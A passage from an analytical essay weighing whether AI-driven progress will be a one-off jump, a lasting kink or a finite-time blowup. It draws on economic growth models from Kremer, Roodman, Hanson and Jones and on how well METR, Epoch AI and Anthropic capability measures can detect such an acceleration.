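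These calculations are probably too optimistic, because algorithms wouldn't keep improving as before. Research also needs compute, and a slower build-out matters more as AI does more of the research. With research returns of 0.8 and a fixed stock of computers, full automation brings only a temporary burst of progress. If capacity keeps growing, the burst settles into a lasting kink, provided that the need for experiments doesn't hold research back. In Jones's equation with AI as the researcher, efficiency eventually grows λ/(β − λ) times as fast as compute, which is four times as fast when returns are 0.8.

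If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, efficiency doubles about seven times a year after automation, compared with twice a year before. If capacity growth slows to twofold a year, efficiency doubles four times a year. If capacity stops growing, the growth rate of efficiency keeps falling towards zero. On a logarithmic chart, slower capacity growth produces a new straight line with a smaller slope, while a hard ceiling on compute produces a curve that keeps flattening. The two can look much the same at first, so figures for chip orders and construction would help to tell them apart.

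### Why the slow loops set a floor

Changes to the software around a model take seconds to days, training a new model takes months, and developing a new generation of chips or building a new factory takes years. Improving only that software soon stops producing gains, as Ord argues. Better training methods face a similar limit if the chips stay the same.

Developers can shorten training runs to some extent. Forethought treats the months needed to train each model as one of two major obstacles to a software-driven blowup, along with limited compute for experiments, but considers workarounds plausible. One is to use more efficient algorithms to finish training sooner. With fixed chips, however, doubling efficiency can halve the length of a run or double its effective compute, but not both. If a developer splits the gain evenly, each run takes about 71% as long as the last and has 1.41 times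 the effective compute.

Suppose the first run takes four months and efficiency doubles every round. Infinitely many runs would then fit into about 14 months, which is a blowup. But if each round also needs two weeks of experiments, safety tests and installation that no software can shorten, this minimum generation time rules out a blowup. Progress would still be extremely fast, with rounds approaching two weeks each and effective compute growing about 8,000-fold a year.

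The chip loops have a much longer minimum cycle time. Suppose a new generation of chips takes three years, one for design and two for manufacturing and installation. AI that designed chips instantly would cut this to two years, so the loop would run only 1.5 times as fast. Shortening the other two years would require faster construction and more manufacturing equipment, which companies would first have to build.

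## What economic history and growth theory support

Chip factories are part of a larger feedback loop, the economy as a whole. Societies spend part of what they produce on raising children, building machines and doing research, all of which raise output later. Economists disagree about whether this loop tends towards steady growth, a blowup or a series of kinks. Their data cover many thousands of years, although the early figures are very rough.

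### Population growth as a blowup

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built the best-known blowup model of human history. It assumes that technology limits population. When farming improves, families raise more children until income per person falls back to its old level. Kremer also assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. If there are twice as many people, technology's percentage growth rate is then twice as high, and so is the growth rate of the population it can feed. With P for population and c for a constant, this gives

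dP/dt = cP²

which is the power law with a growth exponent of 2. Kremer tested it on estimates of world population that go back a million years. The table gives a few of them.

| Year | Population (millions) | Yearly growth until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Across the 37 periods in the data, annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. If that pattern had continued, the population, 3 billion in 1960, would have become infinite by about 2023. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and, apparently as a joke, predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. But as Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, population growth peaked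 at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then halved.

Kremer's fuller model explains the slowdown. Because population can only grow so fast, technology eventually outpaces it and income per person rises. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, so more output no longer leads to more inventors. If ideas also get harder to find, technology eventually settles into steady growth.

Kremer's other test compares isolated regions, so it doesn't need a long series of population estimates. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. By 1500, the regions' levels of technology ranked in the same order as their land areas, and so roughly in the order of their starting populations. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, the Australians were hunter-gatherers, and the Tasmanians lacked even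 boomerangs and bone needles. The people of Flinders Island had died out. If population had no effect on technology, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120. This is fairly good evidence that larger populations invent faster, although there were only five regions and they differed in more than size.

### World output and the year 2047

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a more flexible curve to world output between 10,000 BC and 2019. The model is roughly

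growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output and s is a constant. The constant δ covers influences that don't depend on the size of the economy, such as machines wearing out. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which corresponds to a growth exponent of 1.55. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make the blowup merely possible, but the fitted model leaves almost no chance of avoiding it.

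The curve fits most of history well, but recent growth has been slower than it implies. Ignoring δ and the shocks, a blowup in 2047 would require growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. Roodman also fitted the model to the data before a given date and checked its forecast of the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, while all four figures since 1990 were low relative to them. A kink around the industrial revolution would produce much the same pattern, with unexpectedly fast growth followed by growth too steady for a hyperbola.

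Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, so this one could be a pause. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* adds that periods of slow acceleration tend to persist, and that Roodman's model leaves this out. The commenter would put the date at least 20 to 40 years later. But if the slowdown happened because richer people have fewer children, waiting longer won't restart the acceleration.

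### History as a series of kinks

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000) treats history as a few long periods of steady growth. Hanson fitted three exponentials to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC. In this fit, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and would eventually double every 6.3 years under industry.

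Hanson joined two exponentials, x and y, with the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). The transition is a sharp kink when a is large and a slow bend when a is near zero. The fitted value is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming but only 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. In the second transition, the growth rate takes about four centuries to go from 10% to 90% of the way to its new level, and it reaches the halfway point in 2020. So even in the leading model of kinks, the industrial revolution is a long period of super-exponential growth.

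A simpler version, which adds up four exponentials, had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. This is weaker evidence for Hanson's approach than it seems, because four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has only two or three. A better test is to forecast data that the fit didn't use. With data up to 1900, the simpler version forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. Hanson's preferred version, with the adjustable bends, forecast only 22-fold growth.

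The preferred version has since erred in the opposite direction. It implies that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but output only doubled. The table compares the models.

| | Population hyperbola | Output hyperbola | Growth modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,000,000 BC to 1990 | 10,000 BC to 2019 | 2,000,000 BC to 2000 |
| Growth exponent | 2 | 1.55 | 1 within each mode |
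| Forecast | Infinity in about 2023 if fertility hadn't fallen | Infinity in about 2047 | A mode that doubles output every one to two weeks, probably within a century |
| Recent growth | Rate has halved since 1968 | Too slow since 1990 | Too slow since 2000 |

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next growth mode will speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones did, or 150-fold to 240-fold. That range comes from three transitions, including the one from the evolution of animal brains to the spread of human hunters. This is too little evidence to support a forecast that is precise to the week.

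Roodman notes that an endless cascade of such modes would also be a blowup. If each mode lasted nine doublings and grew 150 times as fast as the one before, a mode with a two-week doubling time would last 18 weeks, and all the later modes together would take less than a day.

### How much the early data can support

All three models rely on overlapping population estimates, so they don't independently confirm that growth has sped up. The estimates before 200 BC come from archaeology and anthropology. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled many of them, joked that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

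Early output figures require a further assumption about income per person. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, an estimate of bare subsistence. Hanson's series comes mostly from the economist Brad De Long, who calculated early income per person from population growth, using a relationship that seems to hold in poor societies. A curve fitted to such figures partly reflects these assumptions.

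The acceleration is still hard to dispute. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before farming and by about 2% a year in the 1960s, and no plausible error in the early estimates could close that gap. The shape of the acceleration is much less certain. Kremer's estimates of the growth exponent range from 1.9 to 2.4, depending on whether the data end in 1960 or 1980 and how much weight short periods get. He found no clear break in 1800 using all the data, but could find one after leaving out the most recent decades. We therefore can't tell from the record whether the industrial revolution continued a hyperbolic trend or was a single change of regime.

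### The condition for a blowup

Growth theory can at least identify which links a blowup needs. Textbook models usually rule one out by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever happens to the economy. Roodman gives an example without that assumption. Suppose an economy has 1 unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces 1 unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. People then have four times as much to invest, so each input rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36.

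Growth in this example gets faster every generation. If growth happens in rounds of fixed length, output stays finite, as Ord's theorem requires, but in the continuous version output reaches infinity in finite time. Output can also shrink if people lose knowledge and machines wear out. In one pair of Roodman's simulations, a 0.3% difference in the starting stocks of technology, capital and skills determined whether the economy took off or fell into permanent poverty.

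Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, gives an exact condition for a simpler economy with a constant population. Output is A^σ K^α L^(1−α), where A is the stock of ideas, K is capital such as machines and computers, and L is labour. People invest a fixed share of output in new capital. New ideas arrive at the rate K^β S^λ A^φ, where S is a constant amount of human research. The economy blows up if γ is above 1, where

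γ = [σ/(1 − α)] × [β/(1 − φ)]

The symbols need some care, because several have other meanings elsewhere in this literature.

| Symbol | Meaning here |
|---|---|
| σ | How strongly ideas raise output. With σ = 1, 1% more ideas give 1% more output. This isn't the elasticity of substitution. |
| α | The share of tasks in producing goods that machines do |
| β | The share of tasks in research that machines do. This isn't the β of research returns. |
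| φ | How much existing ideas help people find new ones. It must be below 1, and is negative if ideas get harder to find quickly. The β of research returns is 1 − φ. |

Each bracket measures one half of the loop. If the stock of ideas rises by 1%, output and investment rise, and capital eventually grows by σ/(1 − α)%. If capital rises by 1%, research speeds up, and the stock of ideas eventually grows by β/(1 − φ)%. With γ = 1.2, a 1% gain in ideas leads to a further 1.2% gain, and each later round adds more. With γ = 0.8, the further gain is only 0.8%, and each later round adds less.

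Trammell found an error in the proof that Aghion, Jones and Jones published in 2019, and supplied a correct one. Jones then asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro for a cleaner argument and published its answer in a note. This proof replaces K and A with powers of themselves, which removes the diminishing returns from each equation. It then shows that the transformed stock of ideas eventually grows at least as fast as a power law whose exponent is above 1 if and only if γ is above 1.

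Although the condition is precise, its inputs are uncertain. Suppose machines do the same share of tasks in production and research, and σ is 1. If φ is 0.5, γ passes 1 once machines do a third of the tasks. Roodman cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that implies a φ of about −2.1 for the US economy, in which case machines would have to do 76% of the tasks. Even with a perfect measurement of automation, economists couldn't tell how close the economy was to a blowup unless they also agreed on φ.

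### Weak links

In Jones's formula, more machines can make up for a fixed number of people. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that this may fail if some essential tasks are hard to automate, because those tasks then limit output. An economy with unlimited software still needs houses, nursing and electricity. As software gets cheaper, people spend a larger share of their income on what is still scarce.

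If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the limit is the same as in Amdahl's law, with shares of spending in place of shares of time. Output reaches a ceiling unless automation spreads to the remaining tasks or people get better at them.

Weak links can also explain why two centuries of automation have produced fairly steady growth. With the same elasticity, if 3% of the remaining work becomes free each year, output grows by about 3% a year indefinitely. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and Roodman concedes that a hyperbola doesn't explain this steadiness.

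Whether AI can cause a blowup depends partly on where the weak link is. When tasks are hard to substitute, extra capital adds less and less, so α or β in Jones's formula effectively falls towards zero. If the weak link is in research, β falls, γ goes to zero, and there is no blowup. If research is fully automated and the weak link is only in producing goods, γ becomes σ/(1 − φ). With σ = 1, that is 2 if φ is 0.5 and about 0.3 if φ is −2.1. Slow progress in nursing or construction therefore doesn't rule out a blowup if new ideas also make the remaining human work more productive.

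### Testing for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In one simulation, described in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, innovation makes capital 10% more productive every year. The elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25, high enough that labour does not become a bottleneck. Capital's share of income rises and economic growth speeds up, even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

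Nordhaus then looked for signs of this in real data. Growth in productivity and wages was slowing instead of speeding up. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in the capital stock were both rising, but each would need about a century or more to become dominant. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates and extends these tests. In July 2026 it rated 6 of its 12 indicators as neutral, 4 as mild evidence of a transformation and 2 as strong evidence. The neutral ones include growth in output and in both measures of productivity. The researchers see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

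The tracker's two strong ratings are for capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, both of which were already rising before modern AI. The tracker compares recent figures with the level of the trend in 2010, so an indicator can score well just by continuing an old trend. The change in the rating for interest rates may be more informative. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated them neutral in an earlier version and now rates them as mild evidence, although government borrowing or inflation could also explain the shift.

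The tracker leaves out Nordhaus's test of how easily capital can replace labour, because timely and consistent estimates are hard to get. The omission is unfortunate, since the weak-link argument depends on the answer.

Other evidence from 2026 also suggests that AI has had little effect on productivity so far. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that GDP is only about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the boom in building data centres, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. Both figures measure extra spending, not the useful work that AI does. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

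*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026), reaches a similar conclusion, attributing the recent pickup in productivity mainly to factors that predate generative AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who directs the Stanford lab, is more optimistic. In Fortune (2026), he describes a productivity revival and a small group of "power users" whose AI agents finish in hours what used to take weeks. These views are compatible if large gains at a few firms still barely affect the national average.

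### Institutions and the pace of change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer an explanation for this gap. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. A hospital or a bank can buy a better model in a day, but may need years to change its procedures, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Current data fit this account. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly, but that most firms use AI only lightly or not at all.

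The argument is stronger for the economy as a whole than for AI research. An AI company can use a new model on its own code without waiting for hospitals or banks to change. It still has to reorganise its work and get chips and money from outside, but those constraints might not limit it during the first year of a fast feedback loop. Institutions could therefore keep GDP growth close to normal while AI progress speeds up inside a few companies.

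Such a speedup would also show up late in GDP because those companies are small compared with the economy. If a sector makes up 1% of the economy and doubles its real output in a year, it adds one percentage point to growth, which a mild downturn elsewhere could cancel out. Open Philanthropy, a funder that has studied explosive growth, cites a definition of transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20–30% a year. On Roodman's hyperbola, growth would reach that range seven to ten years before the blowup. An overseer can't count on a similar lead time for AI capability, which could blow up before the economy noticeably changes.

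Economic figures can give false alarms too. A building boom raises GDP even if the new data centres produce nothing useful, and a fall in share prices can lower GDP while models keep improving.

Economic history gives one reason to take a blowup seriously. Growth sped up for thousands of years while more output led to more people and more people led to more ideas. Population growth then slowed as richer families had fewer children. AI could restore the link between output and ideas, because a company can spend its revenue on more AI researchers and copy them in minutes rather than raise them for twenty years. But the exponents of 1.55 and 2 describe societies in which people had to be born, fed and taught, so forecasters shouldn't apply them to effective compute or the ECI. Data from inside AI companies would be more useful, especially on how much research still needs people and how much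 of each gain goes into further research.

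## Which curve fits public measures of AI capability

Outsiders have little data from inside AI companies, but they can fit curves to published test results. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI fitted eight curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted the results of later models.

### Eight curves and four measures

The first two measures are the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the third from several mathematics benchmarks, using a statistical model much like the ECI's. The fourth comes from WeirdML V2, in which an AI model writes machine-learning code without outside tools and has five attempts to submit a working program.

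The table lists the curves from the slowest eventual growth to the fastest. Time t is in years since the first observation, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula for the measure y | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Steady progress |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Jump and kink |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a break | Steady progress or a kink |
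| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slight, smooth acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Smooth acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ⁿ, with n above 1 | Smooth acceleration |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Strong acceleration, no blowup |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Blowup at t₀ |

To test the curves as forecasts, Epoch AI fitted each one to the models released before a cutoff date, predicted the scores of later models, and measured the error. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. The first cutoffs ranged from January 2024 for time horizons to January 2025 for WeirdML V2, which left each curve at least four or five points to start from. Epoch AI calculated errors for the next model and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and chose in advance to use six months as the main horizon. This test is fairer than comparing how closely the curves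 fit past data, because that comparison favors curves with more constants.

On three of the four measures, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line since 2023. The reasoning split, which gives reasoning models a one-off jump and a slope roughly two to three times as steep, predicted best across these three. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

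To test these rankings, Epoch AI left out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data at a time for daily series. It counted a curve among the best if it beat the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials. On any one measure, several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate precisely.

### A jump and a kink in 2024

The case against steady progress is fairly strong. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion after preparing the data in four different ways, and the size of the kink roughly matches other estimates. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, puts growth in the time horizon at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. On a logarithmic scale, the slope increased by a factor of 2.1, close to the factor of 2.3 for the ECI, whose trend rose from 6 to 14 points a year.

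These results aren't independent. The ECI includes mathematics and programming benchmarks, and many of the same models appear in all three measures. Epoch AI also knew about reasoning models when it drew up its list of curves. The break in the winning curve came from a label, while the break in the piecewise curve was estimated from the data. The label covers several changes that happened within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation per question. So the data show fairly well when the break happened, but not which change caused it.

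Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 may be the exception because developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks with so few attempts and no tools. It adds that it had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a break. If the explanation is right, the size of the kink depends on what developers train for, and an overseer worried about some other ability would need to measure that ability separately.

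The steeper slope may also end once reinforcement learning stops taking a growing share of training budgets. If that happened soon, the period of faster progress would have put capability less than a year ahead of the older trend, according to *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, making it a jump rather than a kink. *METR Time Horizons* similarly predicted that the slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027.

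### The blowup curve missing from the list

The comparison is less informative about a blowup, because the most natural blowup curve wasn't among the eight. In the power-law model dA/dt = kA^p, with p above 1, capability A is proportional to (t* − t)^(−1/(p−1)). Taking logarithms gives

ln A = constant − [1/(p − 1)] ln(t* − t)

On an index that behaves like a logarithm, every blowup of this kind therefore follows −ln(t* − t), multiplied by a constant. The hyperbola that Epoch AI tested has the index itself grow like 1/(t₀ − t), so the underlying capability would have to grow like e^(b/(t₀ − t)), which rises much faster near the blowup. The table compares the two curves, using the same hypothetical starting level of 100 and slope of 10 points a year as before, with both blowing up at year 5.

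| Year | Baseline | Kink at year 2, m = 2 | Logarithmic blowup | Hyperbola in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 111.2 | 112.5 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 125.5 | 133.3 |
| 3 | 130 | 140 | 145.8 | 175 |
| 4 | 140 | 160 | 180.5 | 300 |

One year before the blowup, the logarithmic curve is about 20 points above the kink, while the hyperbola is 140 points above it. Data that rule out the hyperbola could easily fit the logarithmic curve. For the first two years, the logarithmic curve stays within 1.6 points of the quadratic 100 + 10t + t², so data that a quadratic predicts well might be the early part of a blowup.

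A six-month forecast is a weak test here too. At year 2 on the logarithmic curve, three years before the blowup, a straight line with the correct current slope would be only 0.8 points too low after six months and 3.6 points too low after a year. A line is also easier to estimate from a handful of models than a curve with a blowup date, so it could give the more accurate six-month forecast even if a blowup were under way.

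When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, it tested a hyperbola and reported that an exponential fitted much better. The data ended only about six months after the first reasoning models appeared, so this result counts against a blowup that was already close by then but provides little evidence about a later one.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of newer data, reached a more cautious conclusion. It fitted four smooth curves to the results on METR's tasks: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed a lot. On average, the straight line reached a one-month time horizon in September 2028 and a 125-year horizon in July 2032, while the quadratic reached them in November 2027 and December 2029. The analysis also tried a model with a blowup, but the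 estimated blowup date barely moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about when a blowup would happen. The author didn't fit a kink, but noted that adding older AI models produced a visible one that a single smooth curve didn't follow well.

Curves that level off have done no better as forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a team from the Wharton business school that fitted several curves to METR's data in early 2026 and predicted a slowdown. The next model released was well off the predicted path. One such miss doesn't rule out every S-curve, but it shows how hard it is to estimate from the data where a ceiling might be.

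### The record in autumn 2026

Newer models have matched or exceeded the steeper ECI trend of 14 points a year. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Those five points equal a little over four months of progress at the trend rate.

By a rough calculation, Fable 5.2 appears to be ahead of the trend. A line that starts from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 and rises by 14 points a year reaches about 167.5 by 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The model scored 6.5 points above that, which puts it between five and six months ahead. But this baseline is crude because it relies on one model, and GPT-5 may itself have been above or below the trend.

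A model's score can also change even when its own results don't, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, according to its *Epoch Capabilities Index*. This may explain why Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points instead of 169. Three points equal two and a half months of progress, a large part of the lead that Fable 5.2 seems to have.

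When Anthropic's Mythos looked unusually strong earlier in the year, Todd pointed out that one strong release might be a fluke or come from a company that had been behind and was catching up. A fluke seems less likely this time, because models from two companies now top the index, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* But the new record is consistent with a jump of six points, a second kink or the early part of a blowup. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's AECI points to faster progress inside that company, at about twice the previous year's pace.

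### Ceilings and changing tests

Steady progress can look uneven if the tests stop working well. In the formula behind the ECI, a rise from 95% to 98% implies about eight times as large a gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 53%, so one or two faulty questions can shift the estimate a lot near the ceiling. If the faults keep every model below 95%, progress seems to stall and then leap forward when researchers add a harder benchmark, even though the models may have improved steadily throughout.

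METR's tasks have this problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. A kink at this end of the chart could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

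Having few tasks also makes estimates less reliable at shorter time horizons. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, mostly in cybersecurity and machine learning. Companies train their models specifically for such work, and one or two extra successes could raise a model's time horizon considerably. The 80% horizon isn't much of a check on the 50% horizon, because METR reads both off the same fitted curve. METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the method's limitations that getting better at hard tasks can even lower the 80% figure.

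Changing the tasks can change the slope. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, making the trend about 22% steeper even though the models had not changed. This change is much smaller than the 2024 kink, but an overseer looking for a slope ratio of 1.2 could mistake it for a real acceleration.

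The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 of METR's tasks. They found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A slight improvement can therefore take a model across most of that range, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains.

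This could create a false kink, but it probably didn't cause the 2024 kink. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time, and their chart looked almost identical to METR's. The risk is greater for future charts, because longer tasks might include new stretches where difficulty hardly rises or rises very steeply.

The slope of METR's trend is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the individual points are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the line moves up or down but keeps its slope. If that factor grows with task length, the line would bend. This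 could happen if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data from METR.

### Why stronger models are harder to measure

METR's update of 20 November 2026 addresses some of these problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports how well public models perform in work related to AI research, and warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

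Longer tasks raise the ceiling on what can be measured, but they make the measurements less accurate. Paying experts to spend weeks on a task is expensive, so researchers often estimate how long people would take. The older task set already had this weakness. In a comment on the reanalysis of METR's trajectories, a statistician who works with METR said that around five of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times.

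Open-ended tasks bring a different difficulty, because a program can't mark them. In one of METR's new tests, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A result of zero is as uninformative as full marks, since models could have improved a great deal without yet producing one useful evaluation. When models do start producing useful evaluations, several might succeed within a few months, and steady improvement would look like a jump.

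### Irregular releases

The public record also depends on when companies release models and which ones researchers test. Suppose a company improves its models by 14 points a year and at first waits six months before releasing each one. If it gradually cuts the delay to zero over the next year, the public sees 18 months of progress in 12, so the curve rises by 21 points that year and then returns to its old slope. Someone fitting a line in the middle of that year would find a kink with a slope ratio of 1.5, although development hadn't sped up.

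More frequent releases can have a similar effect on a fit, because busy periods contribute more points. One of Epoch AI's four ways of preparing the data corrects for this by drawing straight lines between successive record-setting models and using a value for every day. The acceleration still appeared with this method, so a change in release frequency is unlikely to explain it. The method can't correct for changes in the delay between finishing a model and releasing it, because companies mostly keep the finishing dates private.

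Gaps in testing also make the curve uneven. METR doesn't claim to cover every leading model, and its list lacked time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 after their release. If researchers skip several strong models and then test the next one, a chart of the best score so far shows a plateau followed by a sudden step.

### How far the kink extends beyond checkable tasks

The measures that sped up mostly test mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that harder-to-check abilities may not have sped up as much. Scores also differ between mathematics and programming. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI and 164 on the software version, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Adding more mathematics benchmarks to the main index could therefore change which company seems to be ahead, and perhaps the slope.

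*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the public trend with data OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied.

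The difference in level is weak evidence about the shape of the curve, because everyday work is messier than a benchmark and the companies may define success differently. The slower growth matters more because it suggests that a steep benchmark trend may overstate how fast AI is improving at real research, although four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend.

Hong's test of office work supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI gave tasks from its own work to six models, including the top two on the ECI, and none met the standard it sets for employees. An overseer who relied only on the index might expect these models to replace Epoch AI's staff. Using only the employee standard would have hidden any progress the models had made.

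## The 2026 acceleration at Anthropic as a test case

Public scores leave out models that companies use internally but haven't released. Outsiders now know more about Anthropic's models because the company published slope ratios for them in April 2026, and in the autumn METR examined its internal data to find out whether progress had sped up and whether AI was the cause. People have since interpreted the same figures as a jump, a kink or the start of a blowup.

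### Mythos and the choice of break date

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Its system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gave scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for a kink, Anthropic calculated slope ratios, placing the break at different earlier models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card, lists the results for three break dates.

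| Break at | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos, so the ratio of 4.28 depends almost entirely on the difference between those two models. A jump could have produced all of these ratios. Anthropic later estimated that Mythos was 5.8 points above the old line. Spread over the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos, those points add about 35 points a year to the slope and give a ratio of about 3.2. Spread over the four and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Mythos, they add about 16 points a year and give a ratio of 2.

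Anthropic credited the bend to human research, not to AI. It also pointed out that the slope reflects what went into building Mythos and can't show what Mythos will contribute to later models. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos, so its score has large error bars.

Nine days later Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which scored 1.0 point above the old trend. At the old pace of 13.6 points a year, that is a lead of about one month, compared with five months for Mythos. The smaller lead suggested that Mythos was a one-time jump. Mythos belonged to a new and larger class of models, and as Todd had noted, a company can't keep repeating an unusually large training run. But Opus 4.7 was a poor test of whether Mythos was speeding up research, because Anthropic's staff had little time to use Mythos in building it.

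### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't test those models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR dated unreleased models by when most employees got access. This partly avoids a problem with public data, where a change in release delays can look like a kink.

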